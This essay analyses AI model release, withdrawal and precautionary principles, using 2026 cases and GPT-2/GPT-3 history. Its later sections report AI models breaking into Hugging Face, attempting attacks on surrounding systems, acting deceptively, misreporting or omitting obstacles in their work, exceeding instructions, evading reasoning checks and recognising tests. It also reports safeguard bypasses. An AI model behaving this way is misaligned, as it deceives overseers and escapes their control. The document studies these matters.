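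Such attachment makes it harder for a developer to withdraw a model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally responsive can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment a safety concern in itself. In the worked case, if dependent users lose 30 when the model is withdrawn after a year, waiting and learning is worth 47 instead of 59. That is still well above 20, but the loss will probably grow the longer the trial lasts. So will public pressure to keep the model, which might stop a developer from acting on bad news when it should.

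OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing that it would. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day and that, in response to complaints, it had made newer models warmer and better at creative work. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o, which may have kept the share low.

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that customers could still use a model called GPT-4o through the API. But Wu (2026) points out in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that on 17 February OpenAI also removed the API option that had given customers ChatGPT's latest version of it. The most recent fixed version still available dated from November 2024, so ChatGPT users who moved to the API could not get back the version they had last used.

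### Eighteen days without Fable 5

A government can also force a developer to withdraw a hosted model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of partners. After learning that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software flaws, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled them for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the researchers' finding was too narrow to justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

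The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned the next day after an absence of about 18 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Anthropic had restored access worldwide, but the service had changed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stopped a larger number of harmless coding requests. Until 7 July, users on most paid plans could spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after that they had to use credits. Customers of the large cloud platforms waited longer for access, and Mythos 5 was at first available only to some American organisations.

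The suspension probably took little away from attackers. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found they could identify the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, every model the company tested could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in this result, so independent tests would be more convincing. If the result is right, the government stopped access to one model without removing the capability that worried it.

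The pause gave engineers time to train the filter, and when Fable 5 returned, it applied to everyone who used the model. A developer of open weights could train the same filter in the same time, but attackers would run the model without it.

### Publishing on a promised date

The option to wait is worth something only if the developer might use it. The French company Mistral previewed its model Mistral Large 4 through its API on 6 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. It published them on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral acknowledged that the model could make real attacks easier and said that it had adapted the safeguards. By Mistral's measurement, the model refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. Now that the weights are public, Mistral cannot block somebody who runs them and keeps trying until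 a request gets through.

A developer can find some faults in 23 days. But once it has announced that it will publish, customers make plans, and a warning late in the trial becomes harder to act on. If the developer is certain to publish whatever it finds, it gains nothing from learning, and waiting is worth 19 in the worked case. It is not publicly known whether Mistral would have postponed publication after a bad discovery. A developer could keep the option to postpone by announcing, along with the date, a list of findings that would make it do so.

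### Access that nobody can withdraw

For some users, the suspension of Fable 5 was a good argument for open weights. A hospital in Japan that used Fable 5 to check its software would have lost the model overnight, through no fault of its own. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order behind the suspension an escalation in the use of export controls to keep foreigners from advanced models. Foreign customers now have to allow for another such order. If the hospital ran an equally good open-weight model on its own computers, neither the developer nor a foreign government could switch it off.

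Hosted models can also change while they remain available. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could move sensitive or emotional conversations to a model other than the one the user had selected. A hospital that has spent months testing one model needs to know that it is still using that model. If the weights are published, it can keep the exact version it tested.

Few of GPT-4o's defenders asked for long-term arrangements such as stored versions or open weights. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to sort them, but had not finished checking how reliable the sorting was. Of the 27,560 posts that made a demand, 42 per cent asked OpenAI to keep or restore access, while less than 4 per cent asked for long-term arrangements.

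Guaranteed access is a benefit of publishing, but it does little to justify publishing immediately. Suppose it adds 10 to the value of publication in both the good and the bad case. Publishing now is then worth 30 instead of 20, while waiting and learning is worth 65 instead of 59. The developer should still wait, and the hospital gets its guarantee a year later if the trial goes well.

Even with guaranteed access, a small hospital may be unable to afford the hardware, since all of Mistral's own examples run Mistral Large 4 on eight graphics processors. The hospital would also have to install corrections itself. Intruders have the same permanent access to the model.

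A developer can offer a weaker guarantee without publishing the weights. It could promise a year's notice before retiring a model, or keep fixed versions available for a stated period. It could also leave a copy of the weights with an independent custodian, who would make it available to existing customers if the developer closed the service. A custodian would protect a hospital if the developer went bankrupt or changed strategy, but would not have helped with Fable 5 unless the US government's order did not reach the custodian.

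### When withholding is irreversible

Waiting to release a model can cause permanent losses, although people who favour withholding it often say that the developer can always publish it later. The OECD makes this point about environmental policy. If a government requires companies to buy equipment that has only one use, and the policy turns out to be unnecessary, the companies cannot recover the money. Similarly, if patients die in an attack that their hospital could have prevented with the withheld model, publishing it a year later does not reverse that loss.

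These losses belong in the calculation. If L is the harm that waiting causes during the year, waiting is worth 19 + 40d − L. It is better than publishing now only if:

40d > 1 + L

If the year's delay has an even chance of exposing the danger, it is justified as long as L is less than 19. If the chance is one in ten, L has to be less than 3. A developer that defends a delay by citing the deaths that publication might cause therefore also has to estimate how many deaths the delay might cause.

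A defender of waiting could reply that a developer that sees hospitals suffering for lack of its model can stop the losses by publishing next month, but cannot recall the weights if it has already published and sees hospitals under attack. This reply is good when the losses from waiting build up slowly, but weaker when the delay lets something else become permanent. For example, most hospitals might become locked in to a rival's closed system during the year, and publication could no longer reduce their dependence on it.

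The option to publish a withheld model later is worth less if the developer cannot keep the weights secure until then, because thieves could make a copy that the developer cannot take back.

Hosted access reduces many of these losses, because most hospitals can use the model during the trial, before the developer decides whether to release the weights. It does not help a hospital that is not allowed to send confidential code to an outside company. The developer might let such a hospital use the model on a secured computer at the hospital, though this makes the model easier to steal.

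Even a developer that waits for good reasons can wait too long. Suppose it neither publishes nor hosts the model, and the value of the good outcome falls by 10 each year. Every year it expects the next year's evidence to settle the matter, so another delay always looks better than publishing. If the evidence never comes, the expected value of publishing falls from 20 on the first day to 14 after one year, 8 after two and 2 after three. After four years it is −4, and the developer no longer has a reason to publish. It has lost the original 20 through repeated delays, without ever deciding against publishing.

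## Precaution without proof of harm

A developer that waits for evidence must still act in the meantime, and conclusive evidence may never arrive. People who want the developer to hold back often appeal to a precautionary principle, a rule that calls for protective action against serious harm before anyone has proved that the harm will occur. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, such rules are partly a response to past mistakes. Regulators often disregarded warnings about substances such as asbestos because nobody had proved that the substances caused disease. By the time there was proof, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

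### Harm, evidence and action

Precautionary principles vary widely, but most specify how bad the harm must be, how much evidence people need, and what they should then do. Steel calls these three parts a tripod in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. The table compares four versions.

| Version | How bad the harm must be | How much evidence is enough | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Serious or irreversible | Less than full scientific certainty | Governments may not cite the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
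| Wingspread statement (1998) | Any harm to health or the environment | Some links between cause and effect may be unproven | Take precautions, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |
| The strong version that Cass Sunstein attacks | Any harm to health, safety or the environment | Speculation | Regulate, even at high cost |
| Martin Peterson's filter (2003) | A result below a fixed limit | Any probability above zero | Remove the option from the list |

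Governments agreed on the Rio version at a United Nations conference, while about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the Wingspread statement. Under the Rio version, the developer can't refuse to pay for a staged trial just because nobody has proved that open weights would lead to more attacks on hospitals. But the developer could accept this and still publish the weights at once if it thinks a trial would cost too much for what it achieves.

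The burden of proof can by itself decide whether a developer may publish a model. Suppose the evidence puts the chance of a major attack following publication between 10 and 40 per cent. The developer may publish if critics have to show that an attack is more likely than not, but may not publish if it has to show that the chance is below 5 per cent.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a developer that bears the burden of proof only has to show that its model meets some agreed standard, so critics are mistaken when they sometimes object that it could never prove the model completely safe. The burden also gives the developer a reason to investigate, as liability for unforeseeable harm would.

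One way to set the standard is to compare the two possible mistakes. If missing a real danger costs 100 and a false alarm costs 10, then holding back is better on average when the probability p of danger satisfies:

p × 100 > (1 − p) × 10

This is true when p is above about 9 per cent. If the loss from missing the danger were 1,000, the figure would fall to about 1 per cent, so the worse the harm, the less evidence the developer needs before it takes precautions. Precautionary principles are meant for people who can't estimate these numbers, since anyone who can needs only an ordinary expected value calculation.

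### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein, a legal scholar, objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, because every action carries some possible risk. Under it, a developer could not publish a model's weights, because intruders could use them against hospitals. It could not withhold the model either, because the model might have helped a hospital prevent an attack. Staged hosted access would also be forbidden, because it carries some of both risks and could give the developer too much power over its customers. The developer has to choose one of these options, and a rule that forbids all of them doesn't help it decide.

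Peterson's filter can also rule out every option. Suppose it removes any option that could turn out worse than −50. With the invented figures for the three scenarios considered under robustness, it removes open weights and leaves hosted access and withholding. But it also removes hosted access once the developer considers that society might come to depend on a model only the developer can change, an outcome valued at −80. It removes withholding once the developer considers that thieves might steal the model, which was valued at −120.

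It can be unclear which option is the cautious one. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake that people might save by adding iron acetate, which would harm animals that drink the water. Minimax regret favours adding it. Maximin favours leaving the lake alone, because the worst result is then a dead lake, whereas adding iron acetate could leave both a dead lake and harmed animals. Hansson considers doing nothing the precautionary choice, while others prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. Similarly, withholding a model looks cautious to someone who wants to avoid creating a new danger, but less so to someone worried about hospitals' existing weaknesses.

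Defenders of precaution reply that hardly anyone holds the strong version. Most formulations apply only to severe threats, and the risks of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. In many historical cases, people would have lost much less by regulating a dangerous substance early than they lost by waiting. Defenders accept that a precaution should not increase the overall danger. But people disagree about whether delaying the release of an AI model would increase it, and the history of asbestos doesn't show whether hospitals would lose more from publication or from delay.

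Sunstein also thinks weaker versions like Rio's are trivial, because everyone already agrees that people may act without absolute proof. But opponents of regulation have often used the lack of proof to argue for doing nothing, even when there was some evidence of harm, so a rule against that argument would have made a difference.

### Gardiner's conditions

Stephen Gardiner avoids the dead end by limiting precaution to cases that suit maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. In 2006, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, he proposed that people follow maximin when:

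- they cannot estimate the probabilities, or can do so only very insecurely;
- they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the options they would reject could have unacceptable results;
- the feared results are realistic.

The release decision in the running example doesn't meet the condition about gains. By following maximin and withholding the model, the developer would give up a possible gain of 40, mostly from hospitals repairing their software in time. People care a great deal about that gain, so Gardiner's principle gives no reason to withhold the model.

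A different model could meet all four conditions. Its weights might let a small group design a virus deadlier than any natural one, while medical researchers could do nearly all the same useful work with safer models. Publishing the weights would then add little benefit, and the worst result would be unacceptable. Gardiner's principle would favour withholding them even if nobody could estimate how likely such an attack was. But the principle also requires a safe enough alternative, and withholding the weights would not guarantee an acceptable outcome if thieves could easily steal them.

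One critic, Greg Bognar, considers the principle redundant. He compares it with treating the possible outcomes as equally likely and choosing the option with the best average result. Both methods give the same answer in the virus example, because a small gain cannot outweigh an equally likely catastrophe. But people who have no reason to think the outcomes equally likely may prefer a rule that doesn't require that assumption.

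*There is no core to precaution* argues that Gardiner's principle matches people's intuitions less well than he claims. It holds that several precautionary practices from navigation, taken together, match them better, so it makes little sense to look for one formula. The objection doesn't undermine Gardiner's verdict on the virus, but it suggests that a developer whose case doesn't meet his conditions may still have good reasons to be careful.

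### Steel's proportionality

Steel's version covers more cases. It first requires that uncertainty not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. This excludes some decision methods, such as a cost-benefit analysis that cannot give an answer without precise probabilities. It also requires precautions to be proportional, which means consistent and efficient. *Consistency* means that the principle used to justify a precaution must not also be a reason against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test.

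To apply the principle, people first choose a safety target, then require as little evidence as they can without making the principle inconsistent. Suppose the developer's target is to avoid any decision that leads to an attack closing several hospitals at once. Accepting any conceivable scenario as evidence would be too low a standard, because the principle would then forbid both publishing and withholding.

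The developer could instead require that testers have demonstrated the main steps towards the harm, and that outside experts find the remaining steps credible. The case against publishing meets this standard if testers have watched the model break into copies of hospital systems and have shown how easily users can remove its safeguards. The case against withholding the model fails the standard if hospitals can find most of the same flaws with models they already have. Under these conditions, the developer can refuse to publish without being inconsistent. But efficiency may require it to offer hosted access to verified hospitals, if this meets the target with fewer drawbacks than withholding the model from everyone.

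The result changes if attackers already have a similar model and hospitals do not. The evidence that withholding the model would lead to an attack may then be as good as the evidence that releasing it would, so the developer cannot consistently recommend withholding as a precaution. The developer has to look for an option that reduces both dangers, such as giving hospitals access well before anyone else.

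What counts as a threat depends on the safety target. If the target were that no company should control the tools hospitals use to defend themselves, hosted access would be the threat. The standard of evidence can also be less neutral than it looks. Testers can find out within weeks whether a model breaks into a system, but no test can measure how many patients die because a hospital didn't have the model. A developer that compares only the available evidence will therefore tend to see the dangers of release more clearly than the dangers of delay. It can partly correct this by paying for research on both.

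### Harms nobody has thought of

These principles all apply only to threats that somebody can describe. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster observes that scholars of precaution, who disagree about many other things, seem to agree that it is warranted only if the harm is a realistic possibility, not a far-fetched fantasy. But nobody can show that a harm is realistic before someone has thought of it.

Precaution could instead depend on proxies, features that may indicate unknown harms. These could include how new a technology is, how many people it will reach, how fast it will spread and whether anyone could reverse its effects. Toxicologists similarly allow for unknown harms with a safety margin. They usually divide the exposure that seems acceptable in animals by 100 to estimate a safe level for people, because people may react in ways that the experiments could not show. A developer could likewise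 begin by releasing a model to a hundredth of its planned users.

The most beneficial technologies also have these features. Smallpox vaccination was new, reached people worldwide and permanently eliminated a disease. Chlorofluorocarbons, gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators, were also new, spread worldwide and stayed in the air for decades, but they damaged the ozone layer. Novelty, scale and irreversibility would have been reasons for caution about both. In the first section's formula for surprises, these features help to estimate ξ, the chance that an action produces a surprise, but not v*, the value of what the developer hasn't thought of.

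Speed and irreversibility are still useful because they affect whether anyone can respond. Suppose a release has a 10 per cent chance of an unforeseen effect, which is equally likely to be worth +50 or −50. If nobody can stop the effect, it is worth 0 on average. If the developer can stop a bad effect after it has done 10 units of harm, and let a good one continue, the average is:

0.1 × (0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 10) = 2

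The developer therefore has a reason to prefer a release it can stop, even if it doesn't think surprises are usually bad. Being able to stop a release only helps if the developer notices the harm in time. Some good surprises may also require open weights. For example, a university might modify the model for a purpose that no hosting company would have supported.

Proxies therefore support small steps and the ability to stop, but they are a poor reason for a ban. Researchers take roughly this approach with new vaccines, testing them on small groups before giving them to millions. This delays a good vaccine but doesn't block it.

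### The case for going ahead

The philosopher Max More coined the term "proactionary principle" in 2004 for the opposing view, that people should be free to innovate and that anyone who wants to restrict them should account for the benefits that would be lost. The strongest version of this view takes harm seriously but holds that people notice some harms much more than others. Reporters can interview the victims if criminals use a published model to attack a hospital, but if a hospital is attacked because it lacked a model that somebody withheld, probably nobody will ever make the connection. Developers and officials can expect more blame for going ahead than for waiting, and a precautionary principle makes this imbalance worse.

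Defenders of this view can add that people often deal with unforeseen dangers using tools developed for other purposes. For instance, when filters on commercial models obstructed Hugging Face's investigation of its break-in, the investigators turned to an open-weight model. Nobody could have cited this use in advance as a reason to publish the model. A developer that worries about unforeseen harms should therefore consider unforeseen benefits too.

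Suppose society has to decide about twenty new technologies that it cannot tell apart. Nineteen would each bring 10 units of benefit, and the other would do 100 units of harm. Accepting all of them is worth 190 − 100 = 90. A precaution that blocks the harmful technology and ten good ones is also worth 90, so it is no better than accepting everything. If it blocks any more of the good ones, society is worse off than with no precaution.

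But if the harmful technology would do 1,000 units of harm, accepting everything is worth −810, and the same precaution is much better. Learning from mistakes works only if people can survive and correct them. The proactionary view is therefore strongest for models whose worst effects are limited, and weakest for something like the virus model.

The proactionary view also tends to ignore who takes the risk and who suffers the harm. The philosopher Simon Caney argues that nearly all the benefits of risking catastrophic climate change go to the people who take the risk, while the harm falls especially on poor countries. It is similarly hard to add a developer's revenue and a patient's death into one total. A defender of the proactionary view could accept these points and support restrictions when there is good evidence of catastrophic harm. The view would then be close to Steel's, and the main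 remaining disagreement would be about who has to produce the evidence.

### How developers held back in 2026

From April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to organisations such as the US government. It did so because the model could find security flaws, according to a Reuters report that the South China Morning Post published as *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). The evidence concerned what the model could do rather than harm it had already done, and the danger that intruders would use it was foreseen.

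Anthropic later narrowed the restriction. In June it released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes the arrangement in November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model. Fable blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity and most biology research, and passes them to an older model. Organisations that need more access can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

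Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than the previous version in early testing, with safeguards that it considers just as robust. If that is right, the company reduced the precaution's burden on users without weakening it, as Steel's efficiency requires. On 30 November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) announced that security teams in the American public sector could use Mythos 5.2 once the company had verified them. The announcement did not extend this access to public bodies in other countries, such as a public hospital in Japan.

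OpenAI acted on weaker evidence when it first held back GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

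OpenAI thus treated the model as dangerous until it knew more, much as the Wingspread statement recommends. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the stronger evidence OpenAI had by 1 September. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because the model might have learned the answers in training, OpenAI made a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another assessment, it took control of a computer through a web page opened in the computer's browser. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, but that its safeguards were good enough for release.

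The rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, and paying ChatGPT users would get it in the following days. OpenAI kept the most powerful cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers. It had already foreseen the danger of attackers using the model when it published its framework in December 2023.

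OpenAI was also guarding against a model that attacks systems without being asked to. This harm was foreseeable, but OpenAI took some of the precautions only after its own agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. It then built a test that gave models a chance to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack in 56 per cent of tests run without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

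OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and cancelled the public release planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that on 28 September the company cited internal tests in which the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to exceed its instructions without checking back. The model had also become better at finishing complex tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, found it difficult to train a model that overcomes obstacles but stays within its limits.

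OpenAI had foreseen this kind of fault well enough to test for it, but it didn't know why the new version was worse. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company planned to look for the cause and to keep using the same base model. OpenAI also didn't need to predict what harm would follow. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work could do damage in ways nobody has listed, so these test results are a proxy for unknown harm. They are a better proxy than novelty or scale, which are also features of the most beneficial models.

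OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. In a test on recent flaws in V8 and Chrome, the new model ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that OpenAI therefore tightened the default limits on risky requests, and accepted that this made the model less useful for legitimate security work.

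OpenAI took more precautions as the threat grew, but its treatment of honest reporting is harder to judge. Infobae also reports that the new model is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles when it describes its work. OpenAI had just shelved a model partly because that model misreported what it had done. The comparison doesn't include the shelved model, so it doesn't show how far OpenAI had fixed that problem. If OpenAI published a limit for such faults, outsiders could check whether it applies the same standard each time.

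### What precaution can cover

Steel's version is the most defensible general principle, because it lets a developer take precautions without proof of harm while still comparing the dangers of every option. Gardiner's principle is still useful for the rare model that could do unacceptable harm and offers little that safer models don't. Neither principle supports withholding new models as a general rule, and a developer that follows Steel's will often choose some form of hosted access.

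The principle works best for harms that people can describe and test for. Anthropic and OpenAI both held back because of such harms, without waiting for the model in question to cause a disaster. But they also wrote their own standards and judged whether they had met them. OpenAI said it would also have government agencies and safety organisations test Astra. The Wingspread statement goes further and calls for an open and democratic process that includes those who might suffer the harm, such as hospitals and their patients.

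The principle is much less useful against slow harms, such as programmers losing the ability to check code, because the evidence may not meet the standard until the skill is gone. A developer can guard against harms that nobody can yet conceive of by limiting how many people it exposes and keeping the ability to stop, but it cannot know whether this will be enough.

Even for familiar harms, the evidence may become less reliable. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes a similar finding from OpenAI and its admission that the new Astra evaded checks on its reasoning better than its predecessor in some tests. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test,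 a good result is no reason to relax a precaution. A developer that bears the burden of proof would then have to find other evidence that its model is safe, or keep the precaution.

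## Releasing in order to learn, and what past releases taught

Real use can provide some evidence that tests cannot. Users bring their own problems to a model, try things no tester thought of, and give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. Some developers see staged release as part of acting responsibly because it lets them learn from use and correct what goes wrong. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment.

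### The argument for gradual deployment

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) gives the main reason companies have to learn from real use, which is that no amount of laboratory testing can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* adds that gradual release benefits society. The company expects AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, and thinks their gradual arrival would give people and governments time to understand them, adapt and make rules while the stakes are still fairly low. It also wants to avoid having only one chance to get things right.

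OpenAI does not set out its argument as a list, but it needs at least four premises:

1. *Speed.* The important effects of a release appear soon enough for people to respond.
2. *Traceability.* People can tell which effects came from the model.
3. *Correction.* Somebody can then reduce the harm.
4. *Resemblance.* Early models are similar enough to later ones for the lessons to carry over.

The lesson is useful for later models only if all four are true. Suppose releasing a weak model does 2 units of harm, and a lesson from it could prevent 50 units of harm from its successor. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the lesson is worth:

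0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 50 ≈ 20

The release is then well worth the harm. But if the chance of tracing the effect to the model is only 5 per cent, the lesson is worth about 1.3, which is less than the harm.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect one sudden leap to powerful AI and now expects a series of steps, so people can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. But it calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a later model differs too much from earlier ones, people may rely on the old lessons and respond too late.

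### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It could write a page or more of coherent text, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company listed the misuses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing information such as passwords). It added that there might be others it could not yet anticipate.

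OpenAI published a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, training code and data. It knew some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped few would at first and that others would use the time to discuss the dangers. It described the decision as an experiment and was not sure it was the right one. In May it began a staged release.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI said about the step |
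|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a much smaller model |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Partners had begun to study misuse, and more than five groups had reproduced GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | People found its text only slightly more credible than that of the previous size |

Between stages, OpenAI shared the larger models with four research institutions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the text. On a scale of 10, the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. The comparison was reasonable because the 774-million-parameter version was already public. But a developer that compares each stage only with the previous one can make a large change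 in several small steps.

The Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that detected about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but considered this too inaccurate to use alone. For example, if 100 of 10,000 posts were machine-written, a detector that was right 95 per cent of the time about both human and machine text would flag 95 of them, along with 495 posts that people wrote.

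In August, soon after the third stage, two master's students at Brown University published their own version of the full model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that neither student had worked on language models before and that Google provided the computing, worth about $50,000. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, and that it wasn't. They thought defenders needed such models to recognise machine-written text.

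OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 gave some groups a reason to replicate the model, but it led others to hold back too. According to OpenAI's account in August, Hugging Face decided not to release a large version of GPT-2, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the largest versions of a similar model.

Withholding also led to a new public dataset, which nobody seems to have planned. To train their copy, the Brown students had to build a substitute for OpenAI's unpublished data. In April 2023, people were still downloading the substitute nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

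Synced (2019) reported the release of the full GPT-2 model on 5 November. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then. It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It admitted that it could not be aware of every threat.

How reassuring this was depends on how likely OpenAI was to notice misuse of weights that people ran on their own computers. Suppose there was a 50 per cent chance that somebody was seriously misusing GPT-2, and a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would have heard about any such misuse. Hearing nothing would then lower the probability of misuse only to about 41 per cent. If OpenAI had hosted the model and had a 90 per cent chance of noticing, hearing nothing would have lowered it to about 9 per cent.

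### The dispute over GPT-2

Many researchers thought OpenAI had been too cautious. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summarised the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Some said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was seeking publicity. VentureBeat pointed out that outsiders could not fully check the results without the model. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without enough evidence.

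The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the model, arguing that AI research can only continue safely if researchers consider how people might misuse their models. Someone who held this view could criticise the November release, since OpenAI's partners had just shown that extremists could adapt the model and that detection was unreliable. OpenAI could answer that larger models had become public since August, so withholding this one would have prevented little.

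OpenAI later described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disagreed. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that he thought the staged release was already an example of iterative development. He has a good case, since OpenAI released larger versions as it learned more. The absence of known harm doesn't show that the caution was excessive, because nobody knew beforehand how people would use the model.

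### GPT-3 and the wrong misuse

In June 2020 OpenAI opened hosted access to GPT-3, a much more capable successor. The company again worried most about political disinformation, and limited the length of the model's answers because earlier propagandists had written long articles. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that over nearly two years the company stopped hundreds of people or groups who were trying to misuse the model. Their purposes went far beyond influence campaigns, and included advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. A trial also showed that the length limit had little effect on rule violations.

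This is good evidence for the argument. OpenAI had listed spam as a possible misuse in 2019, but laboratory research had not shown how common each misuse would be. Because OpenAI hosted GPT-3, it could observe the misuse, block accounts and change its rules. The experience also shows the limits of judging a model by a similar earlier one, since nine quiet months with GPT-2 had given little indication of the misuse that people would attempt with GPT-3.

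OpenAI learned much less about employment from hosted access. It knew that some people wrote advertisements or summaries much faster, and that this sometimes created or replaced jobs, but it admitted that it didn't understand the net effects well. OpenAI could see from its logs that somebody had asked for an advertisement, but not whether a copywriter elsewhere had lost a customer.

### Four later surprises

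Later releases produced clearer surprises, most of them foreseeable in kind.

| Release | What surprised people | Foreseeable in kind? | Time until a clear sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's weights, August 2022 | How much sexual imagery people made without consent | Yes | Days |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | How many people used it | Yes, though hardly anyone expected the scale | Five days |
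| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | A sharp fall in technology shares | Partly | One week |
| Claude Code, generally available from May 2025 | How much of a spying campaign the model carried out | Yes | About four months |

ChatGPT was a chat version of models that OpenAI's customers could already use, and the company offered it as a free research preview. A million people signed up within five days, and the investment bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. New York City's public schools blocked it on their networks that month and lifted the ban in May. OpenAI had studied what the model might write, but tests of the model alone could not have shown how a convenient chat window would change who used it and for what.

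The documentation for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had warned that people might use it to impersonate others or make unwanted sexual content. People did both, and some made sexual images of children. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material, reported finding nearly 3,000 illegal AI-generated images posted to a single forum in one month.

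The problem became clear quickly, but attempts to correct it largely failed. Users could switch off the original filter on their own computers. In November 2022 Stability AI published a new version trained on fewer explicit images, but many users disliked it and kept the old one. The company could apply what it learned to later models, but the people in the images remained exposed to the earlier one.

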